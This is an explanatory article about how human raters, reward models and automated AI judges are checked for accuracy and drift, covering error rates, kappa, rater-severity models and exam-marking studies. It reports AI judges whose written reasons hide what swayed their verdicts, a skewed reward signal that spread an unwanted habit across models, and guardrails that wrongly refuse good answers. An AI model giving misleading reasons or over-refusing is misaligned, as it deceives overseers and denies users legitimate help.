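# Keeping Evaluators Accurate in AI Training and Deployment: Audits, Feedback and Consequences

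## Who and what evaluates AI outputs

In AI development, an evaluator is a person or model that judges an AI system's outputs against stated criteria. During training, evaluators' judgments determine what a model learns to do. After release, they determine which answers reach users and what the system's operators believe about its quality. Evaluators can make mistakes at either stage, and their standards can shift unintentionally over months, so companies need a way to check their judgments.

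The criteria are the written standard that an evaluator applies, such as a rubric, a set of guidelines or the instructions in a prompt. A verdict is one judgment on one item, such as a pass, a score or a preference between two answers. In OpenAI's Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies, as Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, they first summarise what the user wanted and then mark several versions of the reply from one to seven, each mark being a verdict. The criteria cover matters such as flattery, emojis and patronising tone, and they bar ChatGPT from claiming personal experiences. They do not cover factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, as Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* points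 out. A rater who applies the criteria correctly can therefore give a seven to a reply with a subtle factual error.

To find out whether a verdict is right, somebody needs a reference label, meaning the judgment that counts as correct for that item.

### The kinds of evaluator

Human evaluators, or raters, are often contractors. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit them for AI companies, and the work comes in small, self-contained tasks, according to the news site Bianet. A second layer of contractors reviews the work of the first. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes the reviewers' instructions. Reviewers must spot colleagues who let AI do their work, which is a firing offence, but they may not use AI or AI detectors themselves or tell suspects what gave rise to the suspicion.

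When a task needs professional knowledge, companies hire doctors, lawyers or bankers. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A computer can check whether code runs, but no objective test exists for the quality of a financial analysis or an advertisement, so these experts also write criteria for judging such work. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write these criteria, according to a Chinese news feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

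An automated judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to evaluate outputs. It reads the criteria and the output and returns a verdict within seconds, for far less than a human expert charges. People often confuse automated judges with reward models, which developers train on evaluators' past verdicts and whose scores they then use to train another model.

Ordinary programs can be evaluators too. A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. It checks only what its author thought to check, but it normally gives the same result on the same code every time. Few fields have comparable tests. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Coding agents were the rare case where compilers and test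 suites could verify the work. A team whose AI agent handled insurance could learn of mistakes only later, from financial losses or delayed patient approvals.

### One verdict in training

A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the one they prefer. Developers like these comparisons because they avoid the inconsistency of absolute scores, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Developers train a reward model on many thousands of these preferences. The model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

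Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the classic description of the procedure, with which OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. For one comparison, training adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the other answer, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first answer, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

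The last step needs no human rater. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. InstructGPT's human data came from about 40 contractors. The reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts, and the final step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model applied what it had learned from the raters, including any mistakes, to the answers for all 31,000.

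Suppose the rater picks B by mistake. Under the formula above, each comparison shifts the score gap with a weight equal to the probability the reward model had assigned to the opposite verdict. If the model already scores A two points above B, another vote for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.12, while a vote for B narrows it with a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. A wrong verdict is therefore most disruptive where the reward model was doing well. InstructGPT's raters also ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so a rater who put the worst of nine answers at the top reversed eight comparisons at once.

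Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, however. If raters pick the worse answer 27% of the time, a well-fitted reward model still scores the better answer higher, by about 1. One contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst, and doubted that it mattered when hundreds of other people were rating. This is roughly right for random choices if few people make them, because they shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. Deliberately choosing the worst answer does more harm because it offsets an honest choice.

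Mistakes in the same direction do not cancel out. If most raters prefer longer answers regardless of content, the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and the language model learns to be long-winded.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where a training signal had a consistent lean of this kind. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Training applied this signal only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion outside it. Answers mentioning goblins also ended up in the example data for GPT-5.5, whose training began before anyone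 had found the cause. A lean towards flattery or confident-sounding mistakes could spread the same way, and would be harder to find with a word search.

### One verdict in deployment

A customer asks a company's assistant about a refund, and the assistant drafts an answer. An automated judge reads the question, the draft and the criteria, and returns a verdict. What happens next depends on how the company has configured the system.

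Some systems use the judge as a gate that blocks any answer it rejects. Developers call this a guardrail, particularly when it screens for unsafe content. A guardrail can wrongly flag a good answer, which leaves the customer with a refusal or a delay, or it can let a defective answer through. Because both errors affect customers, *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, measures both. Wrongly flagged answers tend to come to light sooner, because customers complain about refusals, whereas someone who gets a plausible wrong answer about a refund may never find out.

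In the other arrangement, the answer goes out immediately and the judge grades it afterwards. The verdicts are combined into a figure on a dashboard, perhaps "share of answers that meet policy", which engineers check when deciding whether to release a new version or roll back an old one. A single wrong verdict has little effect, but a judge that consistently errs in one direction skews the whole figure, and engineers then use it to make a decision that affects every user.

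In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, every team with an automated judge also used human review. The judges attached a confidence score to each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can catch mistakes that a judge makes with high confidence, which would otherwise never reach an expert.

### Counting the errors

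Suppose a judge has examined 1,000 answers. According to the reference labels, 100 are defective and 900 are good.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of defective answers that the judge flags (70 of 100, or 70%). The false-positive rate is the share of good answers that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The net detection rate is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

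If this judge is used to block defective answers, it lets 30 of them through and also blocks 45 good ones, so 39% of the answers it blocks are good. If its verdicts feed a dashboard instead, the engineers see a defect rate of 11.5% when the true rate is 10%, and they would still see 5% after fixing every defect.

Companies that run guardrails on live traffic usually insist on a low false-positive rate. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for a local language setting, reports from field use that false positives can spoil the user's experience and raise maintenance costs. Many judges give a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks the threshold above which an answer counts as bad. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lowers recall, the share of bad answers the judge catches. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that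 a guardrail that reasons in writing before its verdict kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-positive rate could not exceed 1%. Nearly all its scores (99.8%) were exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold could change very few verdicts.

Agreement is how often two evaluators give the same verdict, whether or not either is right. If the reference labels count as the second evaluator, the judge in the table agrees with them on 70 + 855 = 925 answers, or 92.5%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the labels on all 900 good answers and score 90% while catching none of the bad ones.

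Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is 0.925. The chance agreement p_e is the agreement we would expect if the judge flagged the same share of answers, 11.5%, but picked them at random. Both sides would then call an answer defective in 0.115 × 0.10 of cases and good in 0.885 × 0.90 of cases, which adds up to 0.808. So κ = 0.117 / 0.192, or about 0.61. For the judge that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, and κ is 0.

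Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common defects are. If the same judge, which catches 70% of defective answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, is used on traffic where only 1% of answers are defective, raw agreement rises to about 95% and kappa falls to 0.20, although the judge hasn't changed. The two rates don't shift in this way with the share of defective answers, so they are better to report than kappa. A table of all four counts (defective answers caught and missed, good answers passed and flagged) is better still.

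Neither kappa nor raw agreement between raters shows who is right. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. With two options and no overall lean towards either, chance agreement is 50%, so 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The reward models predicted the preferences of the raters who had trained them 72.4% of the time, about as well as one rater predicts another, and the preferences of raters outside the training group 69.6% of the time. A separate set of raters, whom OpenAI had hired without its usual screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. This made them more consistent than the screened team, but not necessarily more accurate.

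### How many people, and how common are automated judges?

Some OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Anthropic has confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. The broker Mercor was paying around 30,000 people by the hour in early 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor's chief executive has since put its network at over 100,000 experts, and Surge, another broker, counts its gig workers in the hundreds of thousands, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report.

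These figures can't be added together to get a headcount, because some count people at work while others count everyone on the books, the same person may be on several lists, and much of the work is writing prompts and example answers rather than judging answers. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour. If all of that is hourly pay, it covers about 36,000 hours of work a day, equivalent to about 4,500 full-time staff. Most people in Mercor's network must therefore work only a little, or not at all, on any given day.

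The best evidence on how widely automated judges are used comes from two rough surveys from 2025. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners with deployed agents, but only 31 answered the question about evaluation methods. Of those, 74% used human checks, 52% used automated judges and 42% used fixed rules. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* drew 1,340 responses in November and December, though LangChain sells evaluation tools, so its respondents probably lean towards people who care about evaluation. Its figures were still similar. Of the organisations that ran any evaluations, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used automated judges. Among organisations with agents in production, 44.8% evaluated live traffic and 22.8% did not evaluate their agents at all.

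## Why written criteria and recorded verdicts do not keep an evaluator faithful

A company can write down the criteria for judging an output and keep a complete record of the evaluator's decisions without knowing whether those decisions followed the criteria. To find out, someone has to judge some of the same outputs again and compare the two sets of judgments. Where the evaluator went wrong, someone then has to change something. This cycle of checking and correcting is a corrective loop.

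Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Both verdicts go on record, and rereading the word "accurate" in the criteria won't settle which reviewer was right.

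A corrective loop has four parts:

- An independent reference is a judgment of the same answer by someone who reached it without seeing the evaluator's verdict. Independence matters because people follow suggestions. Tallam cites an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw a model's proposed label moved towards it, and the model then scored better against the labels they had approved.
- A comparison shows where the evaluator and the reference differ, and in which direction.
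- A cause with an owner explains the difference and names the person who can fix it. If the first reviewer simply overlooked the deadline, that reviewer can correct the verdict. If the rubric never mentions deadlines, its author has to add them and have earlier batches rechecked. And if reviewers split over whether a bot should offer a refund or try troubleshooting first, the company's management has to decide.
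- A consequence is the change that follows, whether to the verdict, the evaluator, the criteria or the reference itself.

### The argument for an outside check

The case for such a loop rests on three claims and a conclusion:

1. A text does not apply itself.
2. Its application can change while the text stays the same.
3. A verdict carries no evidence of its own correctness.
4. So finding out whether an evaluator is faithful takes a check from outside.

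Philosophers of law have long recognised that someone has to decide how a written rule applies. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) draws on H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about the discretion that general rules leave to judges, and measures the same discretion in AI training data. The study used 21 principles for chatbots, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two public datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of answers. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so somebody had to decide which mattered more. Even where the principles did not conflict, the human choice went against them in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. These aren't error rates, since the raters had not been given the principles and GPT-4o may have misread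 some of them. The conflicts between principles are better evidence that written criteria leave room for discretion, though they also depend on GPT-4o's readings.

The claim is weakest for criteria that require almost no judgment. For example, a program can check a 200-word limit once someone has decided whether a web address counts as a word.

The clearest evidence that written criteria can be applied differently even when their text stays the same comes from automated judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays with a frozen rubric. In all five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, the newer model was harsher or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A developer can avoid this by staying with one version, but only while the provider offers it, and one of the 12 judges became unavailable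 halfway through the study. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs. A team that tracked this agreement would probably have noticed something, but it would have needed human scores, which are already an outside check.

A single recorded "pass" doesn't show whether the judge was right, and asking the same judge again doesn't help much. Sunkavalli found that averaging one judge's repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. Conflicting verdicts, however, do provide some evidence of error. If two judges give opposite pass/fail verdicts on 80 of 1,000 answers, they have made at least 80 mistakes between them, so at least one judge has made 40 or more. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this logic to build an alarm that needs no reference labels. It tests whether any possible answer key would allow all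 the judges to meet a required accuracy. If none would, at least one judge falls short, though the alarm can't identify which.

Agreement among judges does not show that they are accurate, because they may share a mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 automated judges with human raters on material in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as the humans did, but their agreement with the humans was only 58–66% of the level among the humans. Most of this gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

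Although an evaluator's verdicts can sometimes prove that it is wrong, they can't prove on their own that it is right. When the criteria need interpretation and the evaluator may change, written criteria and recorded verdicts are therefore not enough to keep it faithful. A second opinion is also needed, but only on a sample of the answers.

### The unchanged dashboard

Suppose the judge that raised 115 flags on 1,000 answers works for another month. During that month, the company updates its assistant, which then makes more mistakes and subtler ones.

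| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Defective answers | 100 | 144 |
| Defective answers that the judge flags | 70 | 72 |
| Defective answers that it misses | 30 | 72 |
| Good answers that it flags | 45 | 43 |
| Total flags | 115 | 115 |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Net detection rate | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The dashboard shows 11.5% in both months. Meanwhile the number of defective answers that the judge misses has more than doubled.

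Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the equation behind this. Rewritten for defects, with d as the true share of defective answers, it is:

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × d

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and the bracket is the net detection rate. Month one gives 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.115, and month two gives 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.144, which is also about 0.115. The dashboard shows only the left-hand side, and many combinations of the three unknowns on the right would produce the same figure.

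If the engineers know the judge's two rates, they can solve for the true share:

d = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This works when the share of defective answers changes and the judge does not. But here the judge's true-positive rate has fallen to 50%, so if they put month one's rates into month two's calculation, they get (0.115 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 10%, when the true figure is 14.4%. They need fresh reference labels to detect the fall. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns against assuming without justification that a judge's error rates on one model's answers also hold for another's.

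It also matters which answers people recheck, because the judge's additional errors are among the 885 answers it passed. Reviewers who reread only the flagged answers would find that 61% were really defective in month one and 63% in month two, and might conclude that the judge had improved slightly. If they also read 200 of the passed answers each month, they could expect to find about 7 defective ones in month one and 16 in month two.

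They would then look for the cause. Perhaps the assistant has started quoting an old refund rule, and the judge's prompt contains the same old rule. The team responsible for refunds would correct the prompt, and the engineers would have the judge regrade month two's answers before deciding whether to keep the new assistant.

### Checklists, programs and written reasons

A good checklist makes a large difference. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), automated judges with no checklist passed every correct report but also 75–100% of the reports that left out a finding. With six hand-written checks, they caught every flaw and still passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports. With a generated checklist, they passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. Both lists would have looked careful on paper, and it took reports already known to be correct to tell them apart. A bad checklist can be worse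 than none. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for automated judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Asking for simpler verdicts also helps. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with 2,593 fine-grained criteria, reports that judges' agreement with human graders was about 20 percentage points higher with yes/no verdicts than with three grades. It was still at least 12 points below the best human agreement.

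Making criteria clearer can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the clauses on which a panel of five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two evaluators, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general chat, even agreement among the judges did not clearly improve. A team without the experts' scores would have seen only the increased agreement on summaries and concluded that the rewrite had worked.

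Programs that verify answers are a stronger alternative, since a program applies the same test for as long as its code is unchanged. But that test may not match what the criteria mean. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched developers build checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. All of them wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, and the program written for this criterion checked for the "#" character. This suited one participant, who was happy for the model to turn "#Nike" into "Nike". Another wanted Nike left out altogether, so for that participant the program passed wrong answers.

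Programs also cover only part of what people care about. Han and Kim gave their language model four simple programs, which checked for repetition, cut-off endings, stray formatting and word overlap with the source. The model matched none of them to any of the 75 criteria. Better programs might have covered some of the criteria, but it is hard to see how a program would check whether a summary is coherent.

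A log that includes written reasons also lets an auditor find every verdict that a judge gave under an outdated prompt, and a reason sometimes exposes a misread rule. But a stated reason may not be the real one. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six automated judges pairs of answers with invented labels, one dated 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, and its reasons never mentioned dates. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on creative writing shifted by 71 points, also with no mention of dates. Two judges, Gemma and Qwen, cited the dates in about half of their reasons on factual questions, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

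These are older models, and newer ones may be less susceptible. The researchers detected the label's influence by changing the label and observing the verdict. An auditor who only read the reasons would mostly have missed it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for the habit of giving persuasive reasons that did not produce the verdict. A judge's scores can also be useless even when its reasons are sound.

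### Faithful to what?

Shankar and colleagues found that the criteria often change while someone checks the evaluator against them, and everything above assumes that they don't. Nine developers who had built products on language models each spent up to 40 minutes using a tool called EvalGen while thinking aloud. GPT-3.5 had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in one sentence. The developers chose criteria and marked GPT-3.5's answers good or bad. EvalGen then generated several checks for each criterion, as code or as a prompt for an automated judge, and kept the ones that best matched the developer's marks.

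Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, and had marked answers as bad for a single exception. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. Another participant, reconsidering the hashtag rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some went back and changed earlier marks, while one gave bad marks to answers they thought acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks. When asked whether the finished checks matched their marks, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

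Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. In evaluator drift, by contrast, the standard stays the same and the evaluator's verdicts move away from it. The study was small, with one main task and one session per person, so the criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubt that they would have, because participants were adapting their criteria to the answers in front of them, and a new model would produce different answers.

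For a corrective loop, this means that a difference between January's verdicts and June's may have an innocent cause, but it also gives developers an excuse for lowering the standard. They could relax "all proper nouns" to "most" because they understand the task better or because they have got used to the model's mistakes, and the verdicts would look the same either way. A sensible precaution is to have the owner of the criteria approve and date each revision, and then to rejudge a sample of earlier answers under the new wording.

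Whose standard the criteria express also matters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters whose preferences train a model. Under the extension model, raters try to judge as the system's designers would. Under the evidence model, they provide information about something else, such as a fact or a community's views. Under the authority model, they have the right to decide because they represent the public, much as a legislature does.

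Suppose ten raters judge whether a chatbot's advice on fasting is harmful. Nine say no and one says yes.

| Role of the raters | Is the dissenter wrong? |
|---|---|
| Extension | Yes, if the designers would say no. If they would say yes, the other nine are wrong. |
| Evidence about a fact | Yes, if the advice is in fact harmless. A dissenter who is a doctor may be the only one who is right. |
| Evidence about public opinion | No. The verdict helps to show what share of people consider the advice harmful. |
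| Authority | No. The dissenter has lost a vote. |

A check that suits one role can therefore do damage in another. Comparing raters with labels from the designers makes sense under extension, where the designers may overrule raters and drop those who diverge too much. Agreement among raters is informative under extension and when they report on a fact. If the raters represent the public, Coyne advises against both checks, because disagreement is part of what the developers asked for. Removing the dissenter on fasting would turn an estimate of 10% into zero. One can still check whether such raters read the answers and whether the group resembles the public. Few existing groups would pass the second check, since authority in Coyne's sense requires a random or representative sample, and brokers do not recruit contractors that way.

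Coyne thinks raters should play different roles for different questions. In matters of tone, they can extend the designers' taste, while a question about a medicine's dose calls for evidence from people who know. For political controversies, Coyne favours giving raters authority.

Developers have made different choices, often without stating them. InstructGPT's developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreement with their own labels. Coyne counts this as extension. Yet the instructions asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, so a conscientious rater could have applied a personal one and been counted as mistaken. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as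 evidence. Buyl and colleagues found that Anthropic's data had the higher share of human choices that went against undisputed principles. They call such choices arbitrary, which would be fair if the raters had been asked to apply those principles, but Anthropic had asked for their own judgment.

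## How the judgments of human raters and automated judges change over time

An evaluator that judged accurately in January may be less accurate by June. People who run evaluations call this drift, but they use the word for three different changes, and fixing one may not help with the others.

Sometimes the evaluator changes. A rater becomes harsher after a month of reading bad answers, or a provider replaces the language model behind an automated judge, and the same answer then gets a different verdict. In other cases the answers change but the evaluator doesn't, as in the refund example, where the judge would still have given every answer from month one the same verdict. The owner of the criteria may also revise the standard, as the developers in Shankar and colleagues' study did when they relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most". Some verdicts that were correct in January are then wrong in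 June, although neither the evaluator nor the answers have changed.

### Rejudging old answers

A company can tell these changes apart if it has kept a set of January's answers, along with the evaluator's verdicts, the reference labels and the exact wording of the criteria. In June, it mixes the old answers unannounced into the evaluator's work, has the evaluator judge them by January's criteria, and compares the new verdicts with the old ones. It also asks the people who set the reference labels to relabel the same answers under June's criteria.

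| What changed | Evaluator's verdicts on January's answers (January's criteria) | Reference labels for January's answers (June's criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | Differ from January's | Same as January's |
| The standard | Same as January's | Differ from January's |
| Only the cases | Same as January's | Same as January's |

If both the evaluator and the standard have changed, both columns will differ. The test is also reliable only if the people who set the reference labels haven't drifted themselves. Having them relabel a few answers under January's wording partly checks this.

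Few evaluators give exactly the same verdicts when they judge the same items again, even if their standards haven't changed. If a rater reverses 38 of 200 verdicts, 20 from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, the rater is probably inconsistent rather than harsher than before. A split of 30 to 8 would suggest the rater has become harsher, since chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a thousand. Having the evaluator judge the set twice at the start shows how many reversals are normal.

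Exam boards use the term "trend scoring" for having raters rescore a set of responses from an earlier occasion. Donoghue and Sgammato describe the method in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. The organisers may pick equal numbers of responses from each score category or pick them in proportion to the original scores. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* applies the method to a statewide test in reading and writing. Raters rescored the first year's papers before analysts put the second year's scores on the same scale. Without the rescoring, any increase in the raters' harshness would have looked like a decline in the pupils' ability.

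Rescoring a few old items can reveal large changes in an automated judge. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring 20 essays under the old and new versions would reveal four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points on a 1,000-point scale, would take about 100 essays.

### How human raters change

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters, whatever the quality of the answer. Central tendency is a preference for the middle of the scale, such as using only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 7. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that severity can make one of two equally good models look worse because a harsher rater happened to score it. Central tendency makes good and bad models look more alike.

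Drift in severity is a change over time in how severely a rater scores, so a rater who is equally severe for years has not drifted. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes this drift as a change in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria. Exam programs usually guard against it with calibration, in which raters score a prepared set of responses to show that they can still apply the rubric.

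Fatigue and loss of effort affect how closely raters' verdicts match the quality of what they judge. Fatigue builds up over a session and eases with rest. A rater who has lost motivation is still able to do the work but stops trying, and may choose at random or hand the task to an AI model.

A rater can become less accurate without changing how often they flag answers. For example, a rater might flag 11.5% of answers, with a net detection rate of 0.65, and then start guessing on a third of all answers. If they also flag 11.5% of the answers they guess on, their overall flag rate stays the same. But when guessing, they flag good and defective answers equally often, so their net detection rate falls by a third, to 0.43.

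The order in which a rater sees items can also affect the scores. A rater may implicitly compare each item with the one before it, so an average answer gets a different score after an excellent one than after a poor one. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) include this effect in a statistical model of raters, along with learning and fatigue.

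### Severity as a quantity that moves

Exam researchers usually separate the quality of a piece of work from the severity of its rater with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use it for AI outputs. Their version gives each rater one fixed severity. With a severity that varies over time, it becomes:

log( P_k / P_(k−1) ) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j(t) − τ_jk

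The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j gives output n a score of k instead of k − 1 on criterion i. On the right, θ_n is the quality of the output, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, ρ_j(t) is the rater's severity at time t, and τ_jk is the threshold between the two scores for that rater. Widely spaced thresholds indicate central tendency, because the rater then leaves the middle of the scale only for exceptionally good or bad outputs.

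If the right side of the equation is 0 in January, the rater is as likely to give a 5 as a 4. A 0.5 rise in the rater's severity by June would multiply the odds of a 5 rather than a 4 by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, lowering the chance from 50% to 38%.

The model cannot separate a change in rater severity from a change in output quality, because only the difference between the two enters the equation. If every rater became harsher by 0.5 while every new output improved by 0.5, the scores would not change. Some outputs have to be rated in both months, so that the analyst can hold their quality constant and attribute any change in their scores to the raters. More ratings of June's outputs alone would not help. For a similar reason, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish insist that raters score some of the same outputs, because otherwise a harsh rater with good outputs can look the same as a lenient rater with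 bad ones.

To capture fatigue, which a severity term misses, Mignemi and colleagues multiply the difference between quality and the other terms by a second quantity, discrimination. When discrimination is close to zero, quality hardly affects the score, and as it rises, a slightly better output becomes much more likely to get a higher score. In their model, discrimination follows a smooth curve over a rater's sequence of ratings, so it can rise while the rater is learning and fall as the rater tires. Estimating this curve takes many ratings in a known order, more than a contractor who leaves after 30 tasks will provide.

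### How much exam markers drift

*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report, used records from England's 2008 national writing tests for 14-year-olds. After training, markers went through a series of checks in which they marked scripts that an expert panel had already marked. The researchers treated the panel's marks as correct and measured how far each marker deviated from them.

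At the first check, most groups of markers were close to the panel on average. On the shorter of two writing tasks, however, experienced markers were 0.4 of a mark too harsh and new markers 0.9 too harsh. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient and the new ones half a mark more lenient. Both groups had moved towards the correct marks, so an alarm that treated any change as a fault would have flagged an improvement. Most other changes were not statistically significant.

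These markers knew that the checks were monitoring them and that they could lose their jobs for poor marking, so they may have taken more care than usual. Poor markers were also removed during the process. The report warns that the small samples in the checks were unlikely to represent ordinary scripts.

Over longer periods, average drift can also be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes scoring over three consecutive rounds of a large testing programme in several US states. Raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English, while essay scores rose on some traits and fell on others. The cumulative effect on a pupil's final result was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company, which is a reason for some caution.

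A stable average can hide raters who change in opposite directions. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict how they would behave at the next exam.

This instability is a problem for anyone who measures a rater's severity once and keeps correcting for it. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested such corrections on the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. The corrections could become much less useful within months, and in some cases they became counterproductive. If a rater was harsh in January but average by June, applying January's correction makes the June scores too high.

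Findings from exam scoring probably understate the drift among people who rate AI outputs. Testing companies employ large pools of trained raters, many of whom do the work for years. According to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, the pools in AI work may be smaller, less trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can noticeably affect the labels.

### Correcting the labels in an AI evaluation

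Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to ratings OpenAI had released from its summarisation research. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles on a scale of 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, but also human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

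Three raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also strongly favored the middle of the scale. On the raw averages, T5 was the best language model, and the highest-placed model trained with human feedback came third. After correction for these rater effects, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, above the human-written summaries. The model now ranked first had been scored by severe raters, including Rater 10.

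A company choosing between these models might therefore have picked a different one after the correction. It is less certain that this choice would have been better, because the data contained no independent reference labels to check the new ranking against, and many summaries had only one rater. The researchers also could not estimate a joint statistical model, so they fit one separately for each source of summaries. Comparisons between sources then depend on whether the separate scales are aligned. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

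The correction also does not account for changes in a rater's severity over time. If a rater became harsher halfway through the project, the model would assign that rater a single average severity, raising the early scores too much and the late ones too little.

### What changes in an automated judge

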